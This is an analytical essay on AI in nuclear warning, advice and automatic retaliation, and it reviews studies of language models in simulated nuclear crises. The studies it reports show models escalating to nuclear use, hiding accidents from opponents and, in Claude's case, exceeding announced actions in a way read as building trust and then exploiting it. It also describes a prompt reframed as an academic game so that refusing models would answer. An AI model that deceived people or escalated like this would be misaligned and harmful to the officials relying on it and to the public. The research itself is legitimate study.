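*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes several ways software could help. It could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and point out connections that analysts would miss, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to attempt. It could also reject false tracks. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Software could also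 compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of earlier ones, or detect a broken sensor from odd readings.

During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, a program that compared NORAD's display with the raw sensor data could have flagged the mismatch almost at once, before any crews ran to their aircraft. That program would need only a fixed rule, not AI in the modern sense. The 1983 alarm is a stronger case for machine learning. Sunlight strikes clouds in many different ways, and a program trained on thousands of examples might learn to tell reflected sunlight from a rocket plume where a hand-written rule would fail.

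Military officials mostly talk about the volume of data and the speed of processing it. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command calls speed "probably the most critical thing," because there will be so much data to process. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, wanted AI to save "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor." He said that if a president asked how to carry out a decision, he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He also assured his audience that STRATCOM had no WOPR and never would. He wanted help with reconnaissance and with tracking the status of his own forces.

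Another false alarm illustrates the argument about time. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes how the Pentagon told Odom that a submarine had fired a missile off the coast of Oregon. He later told Brzezinski that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes." If better software had confirmed or ruled out the launch two minutes sooner, he would have had six or seven minutes instead of four or five.

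For now, AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, according to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026). Some nuclear projects continue, such as work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

### Where better software may not help

A warning program will eventually encounter something its designers did not expect. In October 1979, an American radar tracked an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a missile launch. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared to be heading toward the United States. The GAO wrote that false reports of launches could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions." A learning program could be trained on these cases and would probably handle them well the next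 time. But it would have no examples of the next unexpected event, and it might not indicate that its assessment was unreliable. Petrov's computer gave its highest reliability rating to a false alarm caused by a reflection, because the same processing that made the mistake also produced the rating.

Enemies can also create surprises on purpose. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who handled random errors well in 1980 could have dealt with a real attack that began with false data planted in the system. An enemy who learned what a filter discards could try to make real missiles look like clutter. Discarding more data to cut false alarms therefore gives an enemy more ways to hide an attack.

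Neuman proposes keeping a human in the loop to deal with corrupted data. But he also says that if the data are corrupted, "we have no way" of knowing whether the output is right, and this would also apply to a person who sees only the output. The officers in 1979 and 1980 could check the warnings because they had a second source. Podvig asks what would have happened in 1980 if the display had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI program instead of a string of numbers. Calling NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the program had reached its conclusion.

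Greater reliability could make people worse at spotting an error. Podvig believes that Soviet operators were quick to dismiss alarms partly because they knew the equipment was poor. Officers who had gone ten years without a false alarm would be more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports and miss what it does not flag. Yet even the much better detector in the illustration above was wrong half the time.

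The minutes AI saves may not give decision-makers more time to think. In June 1980, SAC's crews were running to their aircraft one minute before NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing. The rule was to alert the crews on any indication of an attack, so a faster display would only have made them run sooner. SAC gained time to think by telling its officers to compare the two sources first. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop worried that presidents might not gain time to think either. Cotton's example doesn't settle this, since a president who gets options in two minutes may feel expected to choose in two more. Conventional war gives some reason for concern. Agahi writes that AI greatly shortened the US military's targeting process in the 2026 war against Iran. She cites the strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning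 about acting on AI assessments without properly verifying the underlying intelligence.

The Soviet Union dealt with unreliable sensors by planning not to depend on them. Its leaders expected to lose most of their land-based launchers and to retaliate with the rest, so a false alarm did not force them to decide within minutes whether to launch. Podvig considers this perhaps the country's most important protection against accidental war. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has also allowed nuclear use on receipt of "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks the statement may serve mainly to keep an attacker guessing. If Russia ever relied on it, a false alarm like the one in 1983 would be much more dangerous.

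## What AI advisers recommend in simulated nuclear crises

A warning system has to establish whether missiles are on their way, while an adviser has to suggest how to respond, which takes judgment about the enemy and about how much risk is worth running. Fiction writers have mostly feared that a machine adviser would be too eager for war, but the Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined the opposite in *Golem XIV*, published in full in 1981. In the book, the Pentagon spends a fortune on a series of increasingly intelligent computers to direct its strategy. The fourteenth Golem announces that it has no interest in American military doctrine or in the country's place in the world, and it does not relent when officials threaten to dismantle it. It ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures scientists on the shortcomings of human beings.

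Most of today's language models will play the leader of a nuclear-armed state if asked, and researchers have been recording the results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an influential early experiment that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. A language model played eight invented nations for two simulated weeks, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, a step to a more violent or threatening level of conflict. The worst was a version of GPT-4 trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more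 aggressive than the experts. The models in both experiments are long out of date, but later researchers have kept returning to the two studies.

### Twenty-one games between three models

The fullest record of how AI models act in a simulated nuclear crisis is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state has the better nuclear arsenal, and the other has the bigger army and a leader inclined to take risks. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

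On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what its state intended to do and an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides chose at the same time, without seeing the other's choice.

The models picked their actions from a list of 30, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw a description of each action but not the score Payne had given it. The lowest nuclear steps were signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration." Tactical strikes on military targets ranked higher, and strategic nuclear war was at the top. Payne also built in accidents. Once a model reached the nuclear steps, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing the model's action with one up to three steps higher, and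 only the side that had the accident would know.

| Model | Games reaching tactical use or higher | Games reaching strategic threats or higher | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. It did so on the fourth turn of a scenario in which intelligence agencies report that the enemy is about to strike first. GPT-5.2 twice chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war. In the same first-strike scenario, Claude began one game by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. It reasoned that acting on flawed intelligence could "trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent," much as Stanislav Petrov had doubted his computer in 1983. Claude then escalated gradually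 and won the game.

A deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. It reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of them with one, and its win rate against other models rose from zero to 75%. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on territory, and in its reasoning it called nuclear use extremely dangerous but the alternative "certain strategic defeat." Opponents had come to predict restraint from GPT-5.2, and Gemini did so twice just before a GPT-5.2 strike destroyed Gemini's state.

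Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming. In one, the players' government faced overthrow. The briefing for the first-strike scenario included the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." If accepted as true, that warning left little reason to wait, even without a time limit.

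No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although eight of the 30 available actions gave ground in some way, the mildest being a symbolic gesture. The most accommodating action any model took was returning its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times in roughly 650 choices. Nuclear steps of any kind led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

Eighteen of the games had at least one accident. Payne's program prompted the affected side to consider telling its opponent, but none of the models did, and the opponents tended to treat accidents as evidence of a reckless character. In *Fail-Safe*, by contrast, the president sacrifices New York to prove that an attack was a mistake.

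Some of the silence may have been tactical. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced. Once it reached the nuclear threats in the middle of the list, it went beyond its announced action 70% of the time. Payne reads this as a deliberate effort to build trust and then exploit it. But the game invited bluffing, because the models chose a signal and an action separately, so the pattern is weak evidence that a model would mislead the officials it was working for.

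### What "95%" means

Most people who heard about the experiment heard a single figure, 95%, which matches two different results in Payne's paper. Both sides engaged in nuclear signaling in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and at least one side reached tactical nuclear use or higher in the same proportion of games. These are very different behaviors, because a government can announce that it is considering nuclear weapons without killing anyone.

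King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gave the 95% figure for signaling in its headline, but later quoted Payne giving the same figure for tactical use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported that at least one tactical weapon went off in 20 of the 21 matches. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical use at about 75% of games. That figure is wrong as a share of games, but it is close to the average of the three models' separate rates and may have come from there.

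Payne's summary for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), contains a similar mistake. It states that opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a model used tactical weapons. In the full paper, that figure covers every nuclear step, including signals, and the rate after tactical use or a higher step is 18%.

Payne's category of nuclear "use" also includes some threats. It covers every step from a single battlefield strike upward, including two in which a state only threatens to strike, either by targeting cities and demanding surrender or by preparing a last-chance strike. He mentions three cases in which a state made a strategic threat without nuclear use. If these came from three different games in which nobody fired a weapon, the number of games with a nuclear strike would fall from 20 to 17, or 81%, which is still very high.

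### Asking the same question five times

In a long game, each move depends on the ones before it, so it is hard to tell what caused a model to escalate. Asking a model a single question, then asking it again with one detail changed, gives a cleaner comparison. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues did this on a large scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, and the company Scale AI.

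Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about how far a state should escalate in a crisis, and the rest are about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear program, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers made 9,514 prompts from the scenarios by varying which real country makes the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 responses.

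In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. The Chinese models ERNIE and GLM were at the two ends of this range. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Each model recommended using a nuclear weapon in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who asks only once would not see this variation. If a model had a one-in-five chance of recommending a nuclear threat on some question, five runs would include at least one such recommendation about two-thirds of the time, so an official who wanted support for a threat could probably get it by asking repeatedly.

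Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, giving five identical answers on 72% of the escalation prompts. It was the most likely to recommend no escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on whether the prompt described a graver threat. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three models, by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference between countries a bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ too. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But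 planners who wanted a model to play North Korea would need to know whether the model's threats came from North Korean doctrine or from the country's reputation, and they couldn't learn this from the benchmark.

Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The original questions allowed only yes or no answers, which may explain some of this. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

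### Asking in Japanese, or asking for restraint

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a much starker choice. Each model advises a nuclear-armed state on its last move in a ten-round contest with an opponent that has no nuclear weapons. Launching wins at once and carries no risk of retaliation. The prompt never mentions civilians or ethics. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, so the prompt presents the decision as a move in an academic game. All nine then took part, whereas Golem XIV kept up a similar refusal even under threat of destruction.

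Touchent ran each version 30 times in each of four languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones when its side was already winning and had no need to launch. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When its side was losing and could win only by launching, it launched in 97% of the English runs and 90% of the Japanese ones, so the language made little difference.

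A further test on the winning scenario separated the language of the question from the language of the reasoning. When the question was in English, Sonnet launched 93% of the time if told to reason in English and 37% of the time if told to reason in Japanese. The instruction itself had a large effect, since Sonnet launched only 40% of the time in English without it. Touchent also examined the model's wording. In the original English runs of this scenario, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it raised moral considerations and in 11 of the 17 where it did not.

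Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, with its large vocabulary for the victims of the bomb, steers the model toward human consequences. This is plausible but unproven, and none of the models mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Using Japanese also doesn't reliably prevent a launch. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language. Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate in the winning scenario fell from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese but rose to 100% in French and Portuguese. Two allied headquarters could therefore get opposite advice by asking the same software the same question in their own languages.

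If wording matters this much, users might be able to make a model more cautious on purpose. Elbaum and Panter tested this in 2025 with a simplified version of Rivera's game. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model, because its developer had done little to make it safe. They scored every action, from minus 2 for steps such as peace negotiations to 60 for a nuclear attack, and averaged the scores for each nation.

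The researchers first lowered the model's "temperature," which controls how random its choice of words is. Lowering it from 1 to almost zero cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. They then restored the original setting and told the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, which cut the score by 57%, to 2.76. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

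Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results weaken the claim that escalation is built into these systems, but they are less convincing as evidence that the problem is under control. The model took roughly six nuclear actions over ten simulations without the de-escalation prompt and none with it. But even if one in four simulations with the prompt normally included a nuclear action, ten in a row would include none about 6% of the time. And if a sentence or two can make a model less aggressive, other instructions can make it more aggressive. Whoever writes an AI adviser's standing instructions is therefore making policy, and the president may not know what those instructions say.

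### One model, very different answers

GPT-5.2 took part in Payne's games, the benchmark and Touchent's experiment. Its results show how much depends on the set-up.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real country | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead an invented state through a whole crisis | 17% of games |
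| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a final turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | Advise on the last move against a defenseless opponent | 100% of answers |

*(Payne's figures count all actions at or above the tactical-use step.)*

Part of the gap arises because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a game counted if a model used nuclear weapons even once. A model with an independent 2% chance of choosing nuclear use each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. Repeated turns could therefore explain the results in games without a deadline, but not in games with one.

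The incentives probably explain more. In Payne's game, the side that took the more violent action gained territory, and a big enough lead won outright. The models could not see this rule, but they could see the territory change each turn. Conceding was a way to lose under these rules, so the absence of concessions is less surprising. Real leaders also answer to voters, allies and their own consciences, and none of these affected the score. The rules can't be the whole explanation, though, because when GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself under them for 40 turns, neither side went beyond the lowest nuclear signal.

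In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, present some early evidence that goals affect whether AI players escalate. In their simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, and they can't say whether the earlier restraint came from the lack of assigned goals or from the freedom to write moves instead of picking them from a list. They propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, changing these two features separately.

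Another explanation is the text the models were trained on. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), wargame researchers Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that few authors have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on published texts would therefore learn from the exaggeration but not the doubts. This explanation fits League and Dawson's experience with Napoleonic wargames, in which the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the war.

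*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, describes a set of simulations in which nuclear strikes were usually limited and aimed at military targets, and the most common results were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining. Its author reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises and political and military analysis.

It is hard to say how people would have acted in the same games, because Payne's had no human players and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. Lamparth's team compared models with experts, but in a crisis that had no nuclear options. Even human wargames are an imperfect standard, because players act more readily in a game than leaders do in reality. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne suggests that the models may lack the horror that has held people back, or that people may not yet have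 faced enough pressure to use one.

Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about how models behave, but little about how human leaders would. This limits what strategists can learn from the games, but it matters less to a government considering a model as an adviser, because that government needs to know how the model behaves.

The newest models named in these comparisons are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and AI companies have since released stronger systems. Results from different experiments show no trend across model generations. Claude Sonnet 4 reached tactical nuclear use or higher in 86% of its games in Payne's experiment, Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, and Sonnet 4.6 launched in up to 97% of Touchent's English runs. Finding out whether newer models are more careful would require giving them the same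 test as the older ones.

### The case for an AI adviser

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, thinks American planners should use AI despite such results. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he rules out letting a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But he argues that a model of Chinese decision-making could help planners in a war with China judge how far they could go without provoking a nuclear response.

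Peters gives an imaginary example in which the United States is considering a conventional attack on a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan. The model estimates a 68% chance that China would respond with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that it would do nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear attack on the base in Guam, and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several. If AI models can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, he writes, "it's irresponsible not to use them."

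His argument is strong. With or without software, planners have to guess how China would react, and their own guesses have not been tested against a nuclear war either. A model's output might also include a danger that tired staff had missed. The fair comparison is between planners with a model and planners without one, and a model that makes mistakes could still improve their work.

It is hard to check whether a model's probabilities are accurate in a nuclear crisis. A weather forecaster can look back at every day with a 10% chance of rain and count how often it rained. An analyst would need hundreds of similar crises to find out whether events that a model rates at 2% happen 2% of the time or 4%. There have been only a few crises between nuclear powers, and none led to a nuclear exchange. Yet going from 2% to 4% would double the estimated risk to Hawaii, and could decide whether a president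 approves the attack.

Payne's games offer a rough substitute, because the models had to predict their opponent's action on every turn. Claude's forecasts were close 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. But each model badly underestimated its opponent in 6% to 11% of cases. Some of these errors came when GPT-5.2 struck suddenly at the end of a game. The forecasts were least reliable when an opponent broke with its past behavior, which is also when a planner would most need a warning. The models were also predicting other models, and a Chinese leader could be harder to predict, or possibly easier because people have written a great deal about China's leaders.

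The usual reassurance is that a person will still decide. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark, makes the same point in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), although it sells AI to governments and favors its use in national security.

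Advice can change a decision even when nobody follows it blindly. Suppose a model estimates the risk of three possible strikes and a commander chooses the one with the lowest figure. Different estimates would have led to a different strike. A model also influences the outcome when it leaves an option off the list. If its lists regularly include a nuclear threat, as those of some models in the benchmark might, officials could come to see such threats as routine. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could amplify the blind spots of the people in charge, flood them with information and speed up a spiral of escalation. All of this could happen without a model having any authority over the weapons, and how much it matters depends on how readily people question its advice.

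Panda and Reddie suggest a more modest use for models. In a wargame with human players, a model could prepare scenarios, look for gaps in the plan and help the players think through what an enemy might do. It would only have to suggest a reaction that nobody in the room had considered, not predict the enemy correctly or estimate probabilities. A model's inconsistency could even be useful, because asking it five times might give the planners several different reactions to prepare for.

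## Automatic retaliation when leaders cannot respond

Since the Cold War, planners have worried that a first strike could kill a country's leaders, or cut them off from their forces, before they could order a reply. An automatic retaliation system, often called a "dead hand," is designed for that situation. It either launches a second strike itself or passes the authority to order one to a survivor.

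The best-known example is in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). An American general loses his mind and sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. While the president tries to recall them, the Soviet ambassador tells him about a "Doomsday Machine," whose computers will set off buried bombs if a nuclear weapon explodes on Soviet soil. The fallout will kill all human and animal life within ten months. The machine will also go off if anyone tries to disarm it.

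The president's scientific adviser, Dr. Strangelove, explains why nobody can switch the machine off. A person who had to carry out a threat to end the world would have every reason to back out, and an enemy would know this. The machine rules out "human meddling," which makes it "completely credible, and convincing." But it can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists, and the Soviet government has kept it secret, planning to announce it at a Party congress the following Monday. One bomber with a broken radio reaches a target and sets off the machine.

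Strangelove is right that secrecy defeats the purpose, though an announcement might not have saved anyone in the film. The president never wanted to attack, so he didn't need deterring. A deranged officer ordered the attack, and one crew continued it because their broken radio couldn't receive the recall. Deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to attack, but it doesn't help when a crew can't be told to turn back.

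### From the preliminary command to the command rockets

The Soviet Union prepared to retaliate even if it lost its leaders. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) describes the Dead Hand as a general approach to nuclear command, which Russia apparently still follows, and Perimeter as one of several backup channels for sending the launch order. Many writers use the two names interchangeably for the Soviet system.

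Automatic retaliation grew out of the Soviet plan to absorb an attack before striking back. The attack might kill the leaders before they could retaliate, and nobody else in such a centralized state could give the order.

The supreme commander, who in today's Russia is the president, starts the process. On warning of an attack, he can issue the preliminary command, which readies the network without launching anything. He would probably also authorize a command center to retaliate without him, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book that Podvig edited. In a severe crisis, he could issue the preliminary command before any warning arrived. The machine in the film is always on, so it doesn't need a preliminary command.

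Sensors then have to detect nuclear explosions on national territory. *Out of the Loop* (2025), by the Carnegie Mellon political scientist Joshua Schwartz and the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, lists radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors. Waiting for explosions protects against false alarms like the one Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983. Sunlight on clouds caused that alarm but would not set off a seismic sensor.

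Equipment at the command center also checks whether it can still reach the supreme commander. If it can, the center waits for his order. The film's machine makes no such check, and it goes off even though the president and the Soviet premier talk by telephone during the crisis.

The authority to launch passes to a duty crew if the leader has given the authorization, the sensors have recorded explosions and the link is dead. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page on the journalist David Hoffman's website about his history of the system, describes three officers deep underground in a globe-shaped concrete bunker.

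The crew launches command rockets that carry radio equipment instead of warheads. For 20 to 50 minutes, the rockets broadcast the launch order and authorization codes to the missile fields below. Later versions can also reach mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. Missiles in silos can then fire without any action by their local crews. This removes the last human check in an ordinary launch, so a few officers in one bunker could fire every surviving silo missile.

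### How automatic it is

Accounts of the Soviet system differ most on whether a person has to take the final step to launch. *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) describes computers that would launch all the remaining Soviet weapons by themselves once they had confirmed an attack. According to Hoffman, however, Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system but had second thoughts and built a semi-automatic one.

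In the rejected version, the command rockets would launch automatically if the leader had activated Perimeter in advance and no order to stop arrived within a set time. If the alarm proved false, the leader could cancel the strike by sending that order. The planners gave up this version partly because the order might not work.

A Soviet document from 1985, which Podvig published in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2006), shows that the idea still had supporters. Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that his colleagues had neglected a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system." Leaders would switch it on in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary." Dr. Strangelove also concludes that the adversary must be told about such a system. Belyakov's complaint is good evidence that the Soviet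 Union was not running one in 1985, the year Perimeter entered service.

Newer evidence suggests that Russia could now run an automatic retaliation system. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop and later upgrade Perimeter, has written that it can operate "both in automated and in automatic mode." In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (2026), the exiled Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky explains that in automated mode, a person makes the final decision and can hesitate or check the information again. In automatic mode, nobody has to decide anything after the leaders switch the system on. Automatic mode would therefore give the machine authority over the strike, within limits that people had set.

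Podvig replies that this capability is not entirely new and existed in the 1980s. This is hard to reconcile with his 2006 statement that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. He may have meant only the rockets in 2006 and the whole command system in 2026. In principle, a circuit could replace the officer in a command center that releases the rockets when certain conditions hold. But Podvig knows of no document showing that the Soviet Union ever ran the system that way.

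He also doubts that the mode matters much at this point in the chain. If an officer's job is to turn a key when a red light comes on, connecting the light directly to the key changes little. This is true of an officer who follows the checklist, but officers can also notice mistakes. When Soviet command centers received a mistaken order to go on combat alert in the 1970s, all but one recognized it as an error, whereas an automatic circuit would have carried it out. The bunker crew could also suspect a mistake, but they would have almost no way to check. *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, a review in The Independent, describes them as "relatively junior duty officers" with no communications with the outside world.

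Podvig worries more about the start of the process, where computers already do much of the work of assessing a warning. If a bad assessment led leaders to issue the preliminary command, they would remove one of the barriers before the crew had anything to decide.

All of these accounts rely on very few sources. The chapter in Podvig's book acknowledges that there is almost no information about the Russian command system and draws mainly on the American analyst Bruce Blair and the Soviet missile officer Valery Yarynich. Yarynich was also Blair's source, so the several Western books that agree a crew makes the final decision may all depend on one well-placed man.

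### A bunker in the Urals

In September 2026, three news organizations reported that Russia had reactivated the system. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on more than two million Russian procurement documents. The documents showed that between 2018 and 2024 the military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometers of electric cable for Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. The reporters also used articles by Russian officers, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026). One colonel wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trials.

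Podvig accepts that there was a big upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated," arguing that nobody had ever turned the system off. He points to a photograph of a poster with the history of the military unit at the bunker, which he thinks shows that it had been operating for some time. His argument is better because large purchases of steel are evidence of construction but don't show whether the old equipment was working beforehand. The colonel's date could refer to new equipment that replaced or joined the old. Both sides believe that Russia has a working system today.

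The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, much like the government in the film. Yarynich later called this "utter stupidity," according to West Hawaii Today (2012), because the system could deter only an enemy who knew about it. He was right about deterrence, but even a secret system can restrain the government that owns it, since leaders who trust that retaliation will happen after their deaths have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. The film's machine could not have given leaders that reassurance because it would have killed its owners too.

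Russian state media now publicize Perimeter. In September 2026 the military commentator Mikhail Khodaryonok told the news site Vesti, in an interview written up by Elizaveta Tyulyubaeva (2026), that an enemy could never escape retaliation by paralyzing Russia's leaders because Perimeter would set the nuclear forces in motion. He did not say whether an officer would have to agree first, and a government trying to frighten an attacker has little reason to clarify that.

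### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on nuclear strategy, argued in the online defense magazine *War on the Rocks* in 2019 that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence." They returned to the argument in a later article there.

Their argument, as Schwartz and Horowitz summarize it, is that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones could leave a president even less time to respond than today's missiles do. An attack might then destroy the American command system before anyone could order a reply. An enemy who believed this could be tempted to attack, especially in a crisis when war already seemed likely. A system that retaliated automatically would remove that temptation, because killing the president would no longer prevent retaliation.

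The argument for automatic retaliation is serious, and pointing out that machines make mistakes doesn't answer it, because the present arrangement can fail too. If a surprise attack could prevent the United States from retaliating, relying on a president who has a few minutes to decide is also risky. An assured second strike might even make that president more cautious, for the same reason that Perimeter might have reassured Soviet leaders.

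However, shrinking decision time threatens both the president's ability to order retaliation and the survival of land-based missiles, and an automatic system could safely help only with the first. It could wait for nuclear explosions, as the Soviet system does, and then make sure that surviving weapons receive an order if the president is dead. To try to save the land-based missiles, it would have to launch on warning, and any false alarm like NORAD's could then cause a launch, with nobody there to question it.

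### Why giving up control can make a threat believable

Lowther and McGiffin want a machine to ensure that a country *can* retaliate, while the issue in Dr. Strangelove is whether it *would*. A threat to retaliate is hard to believe if carrying it out would make no sense. Once an enemy's missiles have landed, retaliation can't bring back anyone they killed. Ellsberg, a former American war planner, argues that it might hardly even punish the attacker, because smoke from the cities the attacker had burned would starve most of the attacker's own people within a year.

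In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how such threats can succeed, partly through commitment. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other sees that this driver can no longer swerve and must swerve to avoid a crash. The first driver gains an advantage by giving up the ability to choose, because doing so changes what the other driver expects.

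Throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken works only if the other driver sees it happen, has time to turn, and has not already thrown out their own. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union foolishly fails the first condition by keeping its doomsday machine secret. If two nuclear powers both announced automatic systems with overlapping red lines, both threats would be believable, but neither country could back down.

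Schelling's other answer was to use shared risk as a threat. He imagined two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one of them can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to end the danger. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance." A government can likewise put pressure on a rival by creating a real possibility of nuclear war, even if the rival doesn't believe the government would choose war.

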